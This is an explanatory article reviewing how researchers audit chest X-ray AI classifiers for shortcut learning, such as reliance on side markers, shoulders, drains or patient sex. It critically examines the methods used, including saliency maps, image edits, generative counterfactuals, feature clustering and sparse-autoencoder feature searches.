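The shoulders tended to touch the top border on positive films and to lie slightly lower on negative ones. The maps highlighted them only on the positive films, so the researchers suspected that the detector responded to shoulders in the top corners.

To check whether the choice of references mattered, they recomputed the maps of several films with references from the other dataset and got similar maps. In the examples, one set of references came from the NIH and the other from the Valencian hospital that supplied the negative films. Both sets were therefore COVID-negative, so the check shows only that the choice of hospital made little difference for those films.

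### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To test the markers, the team swapped the rectangles containing them between one positive and one negative film. To test the shoulders, they moved the shoulders and collarbones to the top corners in each of two negative films.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Change | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film gets the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
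| Negative film gets the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.47 | 4 of 1,000 |
| The same edit on a second film | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | 6 of 1,000 |

(The preprint's caption gives the third change as 6.57, but the two outputs differ by 6.47.)

The new marker raised the negative film's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to just under 50%. The positive film's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. None of the four edits would have changed a diagnosis made with a 50% threshold, so an auditor who recorded only the diagnosis would have missed these effects.

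Any cut-and-paste edit leaves a seam and brings in pixels that don't belong there, which could change the output by itself. The control was to repeat each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the markers, the team exchanged random patches between the two films. For the shoulders, they pasted random patches into the same top corners. They then calculated a p-value:

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

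Here n is the number of random patches, 1,000, and r is the number that moved the log odds further than the real edit did, in the same direction. The formula treats the real edit as one of 1,001 edits. If the marker were no different from any other patch, its edit would be equally likely to take any rank among them, so p is the chance that it would rank at least as high as it did. On the positive film no random patch had a larger effect than the marker, which gives p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 patches can give. On the negative film four patches had a larger effect, which gives p = 5/1,001, or about 0.005. Some of those four may have overlapped the marker or contained another shortcut.

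These p-values compare the marker with other places on the same film. They don't show how many films the marker matters on, since the researchers swapped markers in only one pair, which they had chosen because the map highlighted its markers. The researchers also swapped a pair of markers that the maps did not highlight. The log odds changed by 0.01 and 0.09, and 250 and 900 of the 1,000 random patches had larger effects. In these examples, the maps correctly distinguished markers that mattered from markers that didn't. To estimate how often a detector relies on markers, an auditor would have to repeat the swap on many randomly chosen pairs.

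Swapping the markers raised the model's log odds for one film by 13.85 and lowered them for the other by 5.63. If each marker added a fixed amount to the log odds, the two changes would have been equal in size. A marker's effect must therefore depend on the rest of the film or on where the marker is, so an auditor can't describe it with a single number.

Each film had a marker before and after the swap, so the presence of a letter alone cannot explain the results. But the swapped rectangles also contained some background, and border brightness differed between the collections. Patches from random parts of the film don't control for this. A better control would be a rectangle of plain border from beside the marker, or the marker from another film in the same collection.

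The shoulder control is stronger in one respect, because the random patches covered the same corners. The loss of a marker or a dark background there therefore cannot explain why the shoulders had a larger effect. However, most random patches contain less bone than a shoulder. Testing patches of equally bright ribs would show whether the detector responds to shoulders or to anything bright in the corners.

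### Translating negative films into positive ones

Editing a radiograph by hand tests only features that somebody has already thought of. To search more widely, DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image-translation networks. One network turns a COVID-negative film into an image that resembles the positive films, and the other does the reverse.

Each translation network trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish translated films from real ones of the target class. The translator learns to produce films that the discriminator misclassifies as real. With this objective alone, the translator could replace the film with a picture of a different patient, so CycleGAN adds a penalty called cycle consistency. The penalty is the total absolute difference in pixel values between the original film and the same film after translation to the other class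 and back. Training took about a week for each dataset.

The translated films had whiter lungs when the target was COVID-19 and darker ones when it was not, which matches how radiologists recognise the disease. But the networks also added or removed markers and arrows and changed the brightness of the image border. All these features distinguish the positive films from the negative ones, so a detector could use any of them.

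To test whether the detectors used the features that the translation networks had changed, the team ran them on the translated films but kept the original labels. The AUC fell from above 0.99 on both datasets to 0.14 on one and 0.11 on the other. An AUC near zero means the detectors ranked nearly all the translated films by their new appearance. DeGrave told Physics World that the translation networks must therefore have changed features that the detectors used.

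The test doesn't show which change mattered, because the translation altered the lungs, markers and borders at once. A detector that relied only on the lungs could have produced the same low AUC. An auditor could separate the effects by pasting only the translated lungs into the original radiograph, and then only the translated border. The translation may also leave faint patterns that a detector can pick up but people can't see.

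### The ablation test and its missing control

The preprint also reports an ablation test of the maps. Earlier studies had found that saliency maps in medical imaging often fail to highlight the disease. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the maps were right and that the models did not rely on the disease. To support this, they took 100 films that the detector had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels that expected gradients ranked highest with values from an average film. They then compared the result with replacing random pixels.

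The preprint gives conflicting accounts of the outcome. The supplement's text says that replacing the highest-ranked pixels should make the output more positive, but then reports that it became "significantly more negative". The figure's caption says the replacement values came from the average COVID-positive film and should raise the log odds, and the figure's axes show increases. So "negative" is probably a slip, and replacing the highest-ranked pixels raised the log odds more than replacing random ones did.

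The p-values don't match either. The figure gives 7.1 × 10⁻³³, while the caption gives 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁴ from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. With 100 films, the lowest p-value this test can give is 2/2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so the figure's value must come from another calculation. By either value, the difference from random pixels is very unlikely to be due to chance.

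A more serious problem is that random pixels are too easy a comparison. Expected gradients favours pixels that differ strongly from the references, and replacing those with average values changes the image more than replacing random pixels does.

Suppose a radiograph has ten pixels and the model's gradient is 2 for each of them. One pixel is 0.5 darker than average and the other nine are 0.05 darker. If the references and the replacement values have the same average, the dark pixel gets an attribution of −1.0 and each of the others gets −0.1. Replacing the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, here the one dark pixel, raises the log odds by 1.0. Replacing one pixel at random raises them by 0.19 on average. Choosing the pixel by its attribution therefore has about five times the effect of choosing at random, even though the model gives all ten pixels the same weight.

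The map in this example is correct, because the dark pixel contributes most to the difference between this film and the average. But passing the test doesn't show that the model has learned to use that pixel more than the others. A fairer comparison would rank the pixels only by their difference from the average film. If the expected-gradients ranking still had a larger effect, the gradients must have added information about the model. The marker and shoulder edits are better evidence about the COVID-19 detectors, since they change one recognisable feature and compare the effect with that of editing patches of the same size.

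### Blanking out the lungs

Another approach is to cover the lungs and test whether a network can still classify the images. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, resized radiographs from four collections so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, then painted a black square over the centre. The largest square was 300 by 300 pixels and covered 69% of a square radiograph. They then trained the photo classifier AlexNet to identify which collection a radiograph came from.

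With the largest square, the AUC for telling two collections apart ranged from 0.928 to 0.999. The collections differed in the contrast and proportions of their films, and the proportions could have revealed the source. Maguolo and Nanni therefore repeated the experiment with films cropped to similar proportions, the contrast evened out, and a smaller square of 240 pixels. The lowest AUC was still 0.921.

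In a second experiment, the researchers tested AlexNet when a film's source no longer revealed its label. They trained it to separate COVID-19 films from two of the other collections, then tested it on new COVID-19 films and an unseen third collection. When they kept all films from the same doctor together, the AUC was 0.68 with the NIH as the third collection, 0.62 with Stanford and 0.36, which is worse than guessing, with a collection of chest films from children. AlexNet labelled nearly every test film as COVID-19, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the two negative collections and treated any other film as positive.

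The experiment with the black square shows that the data contain a shortcut outside the lungs. It can't show that a detector trained on complete films uses that shortcut, because a network trained without the lungs has nothing else to learn from. To check an existing detector, the researcher has to blank out part of the film without retraining, and the blank area itself may then change the output.

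Sourget and colleagues took networks trained on complete radiographs and tested them on images with the lungs blanked out, widening the blank area step by step. For most findings, the AUC fell most sharply only after the blank area covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the whole image was blank.

They also asked a radiology resident to read 75 films, some of them with the lungs removed. Of the 35 findings in the films without lungs, the resident identified two, one of which was a still-visible enlarged heart. This makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary signs of disease outside the lungs. The comparison isn't exact, because the resident had to name the findings, while the AUC measures only whether a network ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

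### Keeping only the lungs

The opposite edit keeps the lungs and removes everything else. Teixeira and colleagues trained some networks on complete films and others on segmented lungs. With only the lungs visible, the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83, while the score for other kinds of pneumonia fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. They suggest that the networks trained on complete films had used the text "AP Portable", which appears on films of patients too ill to stand.

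The drop has several possible explanations. Segmentation removes the text, but also fluid outside the lung outline and any diseased lung that the outline misses. Teixeira and colleagues also cropped each film to the lungs and enlarged the result, so the networks lost information about the lungs' size and position. Blanking out only the text and retraining would test their explanation more directly.

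Results with wider outlines are just as ambiguous. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that both networks had lower average F1 scores with the lung outline extended by 15 pixels than on complete films. Extending it by 50 pixels restored part of the loss. When Sourget and colleagues tested networks trained on complete films, they also had to widen the outline considerably before the AUC came close to its value on complete films. The extra strip around the lungs contains real signs of disease, such as fluid, but also parts of the shoulders and possibly a marker.

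The shape of the cut-out can also reveal the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues showed this with eye photographs showing only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They slightly enlarged the cut-out for patients with glaucoma but not for healthy people, and the AUC of a network trained on these images rose to 1.0. The same could happen with chest films, because disease affects the outline that a segmentation network draws. A rectangle around the lungs hides the exact outline, but its size still varies with the patient.

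### Adding a disease with a generative model

When the suspected shortcut is another disease, an auditor can't cut and paste it convincingly. *RoentMod* instead uses a diffusion model to edit a real film from a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". Two radiologists, one of them still in training, checked 800 edited films and judged 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the cases where they were requested. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the model added them less reliably.

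They then took films with no reported findings, added one of the six findings at a time and ran four existing chest X-ray models on the edited films. In all four, adding one finding also changed the predictions for the others. In ElixrB, a large general-purpose model, adding a different finding raised the predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lung tissue (edema) by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another general-purpose model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

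Some of these increases may be correct. The editing model often enlarged the heart without being asked to, in 92% of the films with added edema and in 35% to 50% of the films with each of the other added findings. When the heart has been enlarged, a model that predicts this has detected a real change in the image. If adding edema raises the prediction for a hernia, that is better evidence of a shortcut, because edema gives no reason to expect a hernia. Percentiles also don't show how large the effect is. If most films have nearly the same log odds for a rare finding, a tiny change can move a film past half of them.

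The radiologists' ratings are also limited, because the radiologists saw no unedited films for comparison and the edits may have included changes that people can't see. An auditor could run films through the editing model with a request for a normal chest and subtract any change in the log odds that this causes.

Newer methods try to confine the edit. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that an edit can produce the requested finding but also move a tube or change the appearance of another disease. Its method limits the edit to a permitted area and then blends the result with the original film. This protects the border during an edit to the lung, but a finding that affects the whole chest may not fit inside the permitted area.

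Generated edits can also test a shortcut that affects the entire film, such as the projection. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data with three levels of association between the fluid and the projection. It then generated a version of every test film with the other projection. As the association grew stronger, the AUC fell towards chance on the generated films and declined more slowly on the originals.

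The three levels make this result easier to interpret than a single comparison. Any damage the generator did to the signs of fluid when it changed the projection would also have lowered the performance of the classifier with the weakest association. The larger drop in the more biased classifiers therefore suggests that they relied on the projection.

Both papers also used edited films to train models that rely less on shortcuts. *RoentMod* tested its retrained model with edits from the same generator, and most of the unwanted changes disappeared. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* warns that a model could pass such a test by learning how that generator edits films, so it used a different generator for the audit. The retrained model in *RoentMod* also did better on real films, including on five of six findings at outside hospitals, which is separate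 evidence in its favour.

### Switching off part of the network

An auditor can also edit the model instead of the radiograph. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did this with the attention head that highlighted corner text, which they found by searching the 144 heads of a vision transformer for unusually concentrated attention. On one film, this head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch with text, compared with the 0.5% expected if attention were spread evenly.

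The transformer containing the head had been trained on ordinary photographs and no chest films, so the head's attention to the corner can't be a shortcut learned from hospital data. It is more likely a general response to local contrast, which was higher in the corners the head attended to. After the whole network was trained on 200 chest films, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 films where it had done so before.

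Switching off the head in a network for diagnosing chest films changed the labels of 6 of 123 films with the corner pattern and 4 of 77 without it. The rates are about equal, but few labels changed in either group. In a second network, only one label changed across all 200 films.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi take these results as evidence that tests of a model's output cannot detect such a shortcut. But switching off a head is a poor substitute for removing the text. They suggest that other heads may still respond to the text. The disabled head may also have had other functions, which would explain why labels also changed on films without the corner pattern. A more direct test would use the films they had already edited by filling in the corner text with surrounding texture. Comparing the diagnostic networks' log odds on the original and edited films would show how much the text affects the diagnosis,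 however many heads respond to it.

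## Whether maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

Auditors need a reason to suspect a shortcut before they can test it by editing the film. A saliency map is supposed to provide that reason by highlighting something unexpected. The best-known successes are weak evidence that maps can do this. The shortcut in the altered digits was planted, and Zech and colleagues had written about laterality tokens two years before DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between films.

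### Planting a shortcut in hand and knee X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a network that grades knee arthritis by a hospital tag the engineer doesn't know about.

Networks were trained on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, an artificial signal was tied to one class. For bone age, the tag "MGH" was added to the X-rays of children before puberty. In other versions of the data, the signal was a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

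To check whether a network relied on the signal, they took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the signal's class. They then added the signal and measured the share of images that the network switched to that class. They called a network spurious if this share was above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

The study covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients with a black reference image, but not expected gradients. It compares maps in three ways:

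- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because the spurious network's maps then give no hint that anything is wrong.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of images containing the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal network's maps then look like those of a network that relies on the signal.

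All three use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise scored less than 0.001. The table gives the bone-age results for the tag. Its last column compares the normal network's maps of tagged films with the ideal map.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network against ideal map |
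|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the film contained it and the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation scored highest in that case (0.81) and also when the network ignored the tag (0.61), although its maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised. The difference between its two scores is about the same as for integrated gradients, which scored 0.67 and 0.46.

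That difference matters more to an auditor than the known-signal score alone, and it was smaller in the other tasks. Integrated gradients scored 0.47 and 0.41 on knees and 0.79 and 0.77 on dogs. For plain gradients on dogs, the maps matched the tag slightly better when the network didn't rely on it (0.76) than when it did (0.71).

### Why a map can highlight an ignored tag and miss a blur

With a black reference, integrated gradients exaggerates bright objects such as a white tag. This can't fully explain why the maps highlighted a tag the model didn't use, because plain gradients, which need no reference, highlighted it too. The early layers of most image networks respond to sharp contrast, and training on films without tags doesn't teach a network to ignore them.

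Some of these false alarms may be accurate, because the spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class. If a tag moved the log odds by 1 without changing the prediction, the network would still be labelled "normal", but a faithful map should give the tag some attribution.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. The known-signal score for bone age fell to 0.19 for integrated gradients and 0.13 for guided backpropagation, and no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks. A blur adds no outline or object to the image, and the network can recognise it from missing detail almost anywhere in the background. Much of the background of a hand X-ray is also dark, so attributions measured against a black reference are close to zero there.

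The low scores may exaggerate the failure, because the ideal map highlights the entire background and a map that correctly highlighted one informative strip would score badly. Another table in the appendix, for networks that rely on the blur in hand X-rays, lists scores of 0.49 for integrated gradients and 0.92 for guided backpropagation on what seems to be the same comparison. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

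Based on these experiments, Adebayo and colleagues advise that confirming a model's reliance on a visible signal requires a film that contains the signal and a map that explains the class it goes with. An auditor who does not suspect the signal may have neither. The same problem affected the two other kinds of explanation in the study. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the concepts were only parts of the hand, such as the wrist and finger joints, TCAV could not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones.

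### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. They warned one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

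| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was good enough without a warning, since no group's median rating fell below the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the model that relied on a spurious signal.

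The ratings suggest that the SmoothGrad maps helped a little. People who saw them rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning. People who saw only predictions and had no warning rated both models 4. The paper marks the unwarned SmoothGrad group's rating of the spurious model as statistically significant. But a drop from 4 to 3 would stop few models from being used in a hospital. The experiment also doesn't show how radiologists or experienced auditors would do with chest X-rays, where they know what a normal image looks like.

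### Information that viewers can't see

On the paper's scale, a cause-for-concern score of 0.35 means that the spurious and normal networks produce only weakly similar maps for ordinary X-rays. That is an odd basis for concluding that maps give no warning. Only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75, produced maps that were close to highly similar.

The differences could still be useless for detecting the shortcut, because two normal networks with different random starting weights may produce maps that differ just as much. The tables don't include that comparison. If two normal networks also scored 0.35, the difference would not be evidence of the shortcut, but if they scored 0.8, it would be a strong clue.

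Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in a direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from a single map whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 spurious networks, which rely on it, and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind, then measured its accuracy on maps of new images from the remaining 30 of each kind. Random guessing would score 50%.

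The idea behind the score comes from information theory. If the classifier were as good as possible, its average loss, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the maps of spurious networks and those of clean networks. D is 0 if the two sets of maps have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

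The shortcuts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe and random noise on every pixel. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with integrated gradients on two artificial image datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Unrelated images" contain no shortcut and belong to classes that had none in training.

| Shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
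|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, a classifier could nearly always identify a spurious network from one map of an unrelated image, even when the shortcut was noise with no location. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used. On dSprites, the classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time on images that belonged to the shortcut's class but did not contain the shortcut. An auditor would face the same situation if the X-rays they happened to check lacked the shortcut.

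The reply also exposes a weakness in the similarity scores. On 3dshapes with the square, the cause-for-concern score was 0.83, which means the maps of spurious and clean networks were highly similar by the earlier scale, yet the classifier distinguished them without error. In another test, Cardozo and colleagues scored artificial maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any network. These maps had a known-signal score of 0.965, close to the 1.0 of a perfect map. A similarity score, high or low, therefore can't show how much a map reveals about a shortcut.

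But the classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks that had the exact shortcut it had to detect. To train such a classifier for chest films, an auditor would first have to plant the shortcut, and so would already have thought of it. The classifier may also have picked up other traces of the altered training data. The experiment shows that, at least for toy images, the maps contain more information than people see in them, but it doesn't provide a way to extract that information when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

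### Sorting thousands of maps into groups

Another approach is to let a computer sort the maps and have a person examine the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced such a method in 2019, called spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, and found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner. SpRAy suits a shortcut that appears on only some films, because the maps of those films should resemble each other even if a viewer who opens a few maps at random never sees one. It works as follows:

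1. Compute a map for every image, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, and shrink it if necessary.
2. Measure the similarity of two maps as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical maps score 1 and very different ones close to 0. Keep only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours.
3. Use these links to give each map a few coordinates, so that maps with many neighbours in common lie close together. The coordinates are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities.
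4. Plot the maps or group them automatically, then look at images from each group to work out what they share.

A network that recognised some films by a metal token and the others by the lungs should produce two groups of saliency maps. The analyst does not need to know beforehand how many groups there will be or what they mean.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found SpRAy hard to use. Their test required SpRAy to label every image by its value of the shortcut feature. They used five image collections, none of them radiographs, and made two versions of each of four collections, with different patterns of bias. These eight versions had only 1,000 images each, with just ten in the rarest combinations of class and shortcut.

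SpRAy did this almost perfectly for artificial squares whose background brightness predicted the class. For faces with a watermark, where a bolder watermark usually meant a smile, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the bold-watermark group, only six of them correctly. It gave no usable labels when the shortcut was the person's gender. Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of the nine data sets. Automatic grouping hardly ever worked, so they drew the groups by hand on plots after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done the same.

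Two of the failures are more encouraging for an audit. In one set of microscope slides, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar instead of by the colour differences between hospitals that the researchers had in mind. In the face images labelled by hair colour, it often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these results against SpRAy because it missed the intended shortcut. But the black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was a plausible shortcut that nobody had planned. Erasing the bar would have tested whether the network relied on it.

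The task was also harder than an auditor's, because SpRAy can raise a suspicion by producing just one group whose images obviously share something, without labelling every image correctly. Chest collections are often a hundred times larger, which should help with rare markers. But the distance between two maps depends on where they are bright, so films with a token in the left corner could be grouped separately from films with the same token in the right corner. Differences in how patients stand could also separate films that the model treats alike.

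### Searching the features inside the model

A map of pixels shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to decide what it is. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, instead search for shortcuts among the features inside a network. One of their experiments concerns collapsed lungs and chest drains.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of RAD-DINO, an image network for radiographs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each internal activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 64 out of 12,288. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, and the researchers can see where on a film it is active. They kept the 120 features that best separated films with a collapsed lung from the others. A language model then described each feature and scored from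 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue instead of evidence of a collapsed lung.

Thirty-eight features scored at least 8, including chest drains, heart monitor leads, the top border with its printed text and side markers, and the edge of a black padding strip at the bottom. The prompt did not specifically mention any of these. A second prompt, limited to tubes and drains, yielded 24 features.

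To test whether the features mattered, they trained a classifier on 1,152 films in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They then measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. Accuracy in the worst group was only 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced films. In several of the versions they tried, penalising the classifier for relying on the suspicious features raised worst-group accuracy to at least 56.0%.

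This is good evidence that the list contained the shortcut, but the search still depended on drain labels. The language model did not see them, but the researchers used them to choose their settings and to assemble the 600 films, split equally among all four combinations, on which they turned its list into a penalty. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The experiment also penalised many features together, so it does not show that the classifier relied on the text or the padding as well as the drain.

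Drains are also a well-known shortcut, so the language model's training data probably described them. The model could still help an auditor who didn't know about them, and it can check thousands of features. It is less useful for a cue that has no name or that doctors haven't recognised as misleading. For a feature such as "slightly grainy lower lung", its answer would only be a guess about whether disease or the scanner caused the grain.

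### Letting a generator find the difference

Generative models offer another way to search for a shortcut without naming it first. *DeCoDEx* (2024) describes a test with a planted shortcut, a black dot in the centre of some Stanford chest films. Most films with fluid around the lungs had the dot, and few healthy films did. When a generator edited films to change the classifier's diagnosis, it mainly altered the dot. An auditor who compared the films before and after editing would have noticed the dot without already suspecting it.

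The paper's proposed method adds a detector for the artefact and steers the edits away from it, so that they show signs of disease. This helps someone who wants to see what the disease looks like, but an auditor should avoid it because it hides the evidence that the classifier relies on the dot.

Generated radiographs can also reveal shortcuts. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) presents DiffChest, a system whose synthetic radiographs of a disease often include things that accompany it, such as a catheter. Three radiologists then checked real radiographs and found the same things in a large proportion of them. This identifies possible shortcuts in the training data but doesn't show whether a particular detector relies on them, which editing a radiograph can test.

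### Shortcuts that have no location

Some shortcuts, such as exposure, the grain of a particular scanner or compression artifacts, affect the whole image. They can influence the model's predictions and still be almost invisible on a map.

Suppose a model adds 40 times a film's average brightness to its log odds, and one film is 0.05 brighter than the references at every pixel. The extra brightness raises the log odds by 2.0, which is divided among 50,176 pixels, so each pixel gets an attribution of 0.00004. If a marker of 200 pixels contributes 1.0, each of its pixels gets 0.005. The marker will look 125 times as bright on the map, although the film's extra brightness has twice the marker's total effect on the log odds.

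Anatomical enrichment doesn't help, because it is 1 in every region when the attribution is spread evenly. The signed sums give a clue, since random noise would mostly cancel, but in this example lungs covering 30% of the film get 0.6 log odds and a border covering 36% gets 0.72. Averaging over the test set can hide the effect, though, because dark films get negative values and bright films positive ones. It's easier to plot each film's log odds against its average brightness, or to brighten the film slightly and run the model again.

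Texture is harder to examine because it depends on relations between neighbouring pixels. It may also be clearest in a network's earlier layers. Pedersen and colleagues cite evidence that a shortcut made of noise across the whole image emerges in the early layers, while a red square emerges in the later ones. Delzer and Bender similarly found that, for background brightness, SpRAy gave clearer groups from a middle layer than from one near the output. Grad-CAM usually draws on the last convolutional layer, so it may be a poor choice for such cues.

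People may also be unable to recognise signs of a patient's sex or race, even when a map highlights them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites a study by Gichoya and colleagues in which networks recognised race in several kinds of medical image from signs that experts could not see. The paper's own method, OSCAR, therefore works without anyone interpreting a map. As described earlier, it compares the region rankings of the audited model, a balanced model and a model that predicts the attribute.

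OSCAR summarises the comparison with a partial correlation, which measures how similar the audited model's ranking is to the attribute model's after removing what both share with the balanced model. If r is the correlation between the audited and attribute models' rankings, and a and b are their correlations with the balanced model's ranking, the partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

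With r = 0.8 and a = b = 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.44/0.64, or 0.69. With r = 0.36 and the same a and b, it is zero, because the balanced model accounts for all the similarity.

In the chest X-ray experiment, 4,975 of the 10,000 training films showed women with fluid around the lungs and 4,975 showed men without it. The other 50 broke this pattern. The partial correlation with the model that predicts sex was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. When the researchers added more films that broke the pattern, the correlation fell towards zero. The regions responsible were scattered over the film, especially for the first type of network, and the researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the cue.

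These correlations are probably less certain than they look. Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps give neighbouring regions similar values, but the significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by weakening the regions that OSCAR identified. On photographs of faces, where the label was blond hair and the attribute was gender, one network's accuracy in its worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On chest films, it rose only from 26% to 30% for the same type of network and fell slightly for the other, perhaps because weakening a few regions can't remove a cue that is spread across the whole image.

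OSCAR can find where a suspected attribute matters, but it can't identify an attribute nobody suspects. To test for reliance on sex, someone has to record each patient's sex and train a model to predict it. Showing that the audited network contains information about sex doesn't prove that the network uses it. A simple classifier predicted patients' sex almost as well from the balanced network's features (AUC 0.909) as from the biased network's (0.924). The two networks differed in how they used that information, and this showed in their errors. On test films with equal numbers of men and women in each diagnosis, the biased network was right for only 26% of its worst group. An auditor who knows the patients' sex can compare accuracy across groups without computing a map.

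## Whether a map centred on the chest means the prediction is right

Hospitals that use a chest X-ray model may display a saliency map beside each prediction, hoping that doctors will distrust a finding if the map highlights the wrong place. This can work only if maps for wrong predictions differ from those for right ones. Most studies have instead tested whether maps highlight the same places as radiologists do.

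### Maps against radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients but not expected gradients, on X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts' outlines match.

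The study measured overlap with the outlines (IoU) and the hit rate, the share of findings for which the brightest point of the map lies inside the outline. The radiologists' hit rate used a single point they chose as most representative of the finding. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower.

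Newer models have similar trouble. *XBench* (2025) tested seven models trained on images and text together, using 12,601 cases with 36 kinds of finding. Training on chest X-rays helped the models locate large, well-defined findings, but they still located small lesions and diffuse disease poorly.

A map can also miss the relevant area when the prediction is right. The network that Saporta and colleagues used was very good at recognising films with tubes, pacemakers and other devices (AUC 0.969), but the map's brightest point lay on a device in only 35.5% of cases. They point out that a bad match could mean that the map is unfaithful to a sound model, that it faithfully shows the model relying on something else, or that both the map and the model are flawed.

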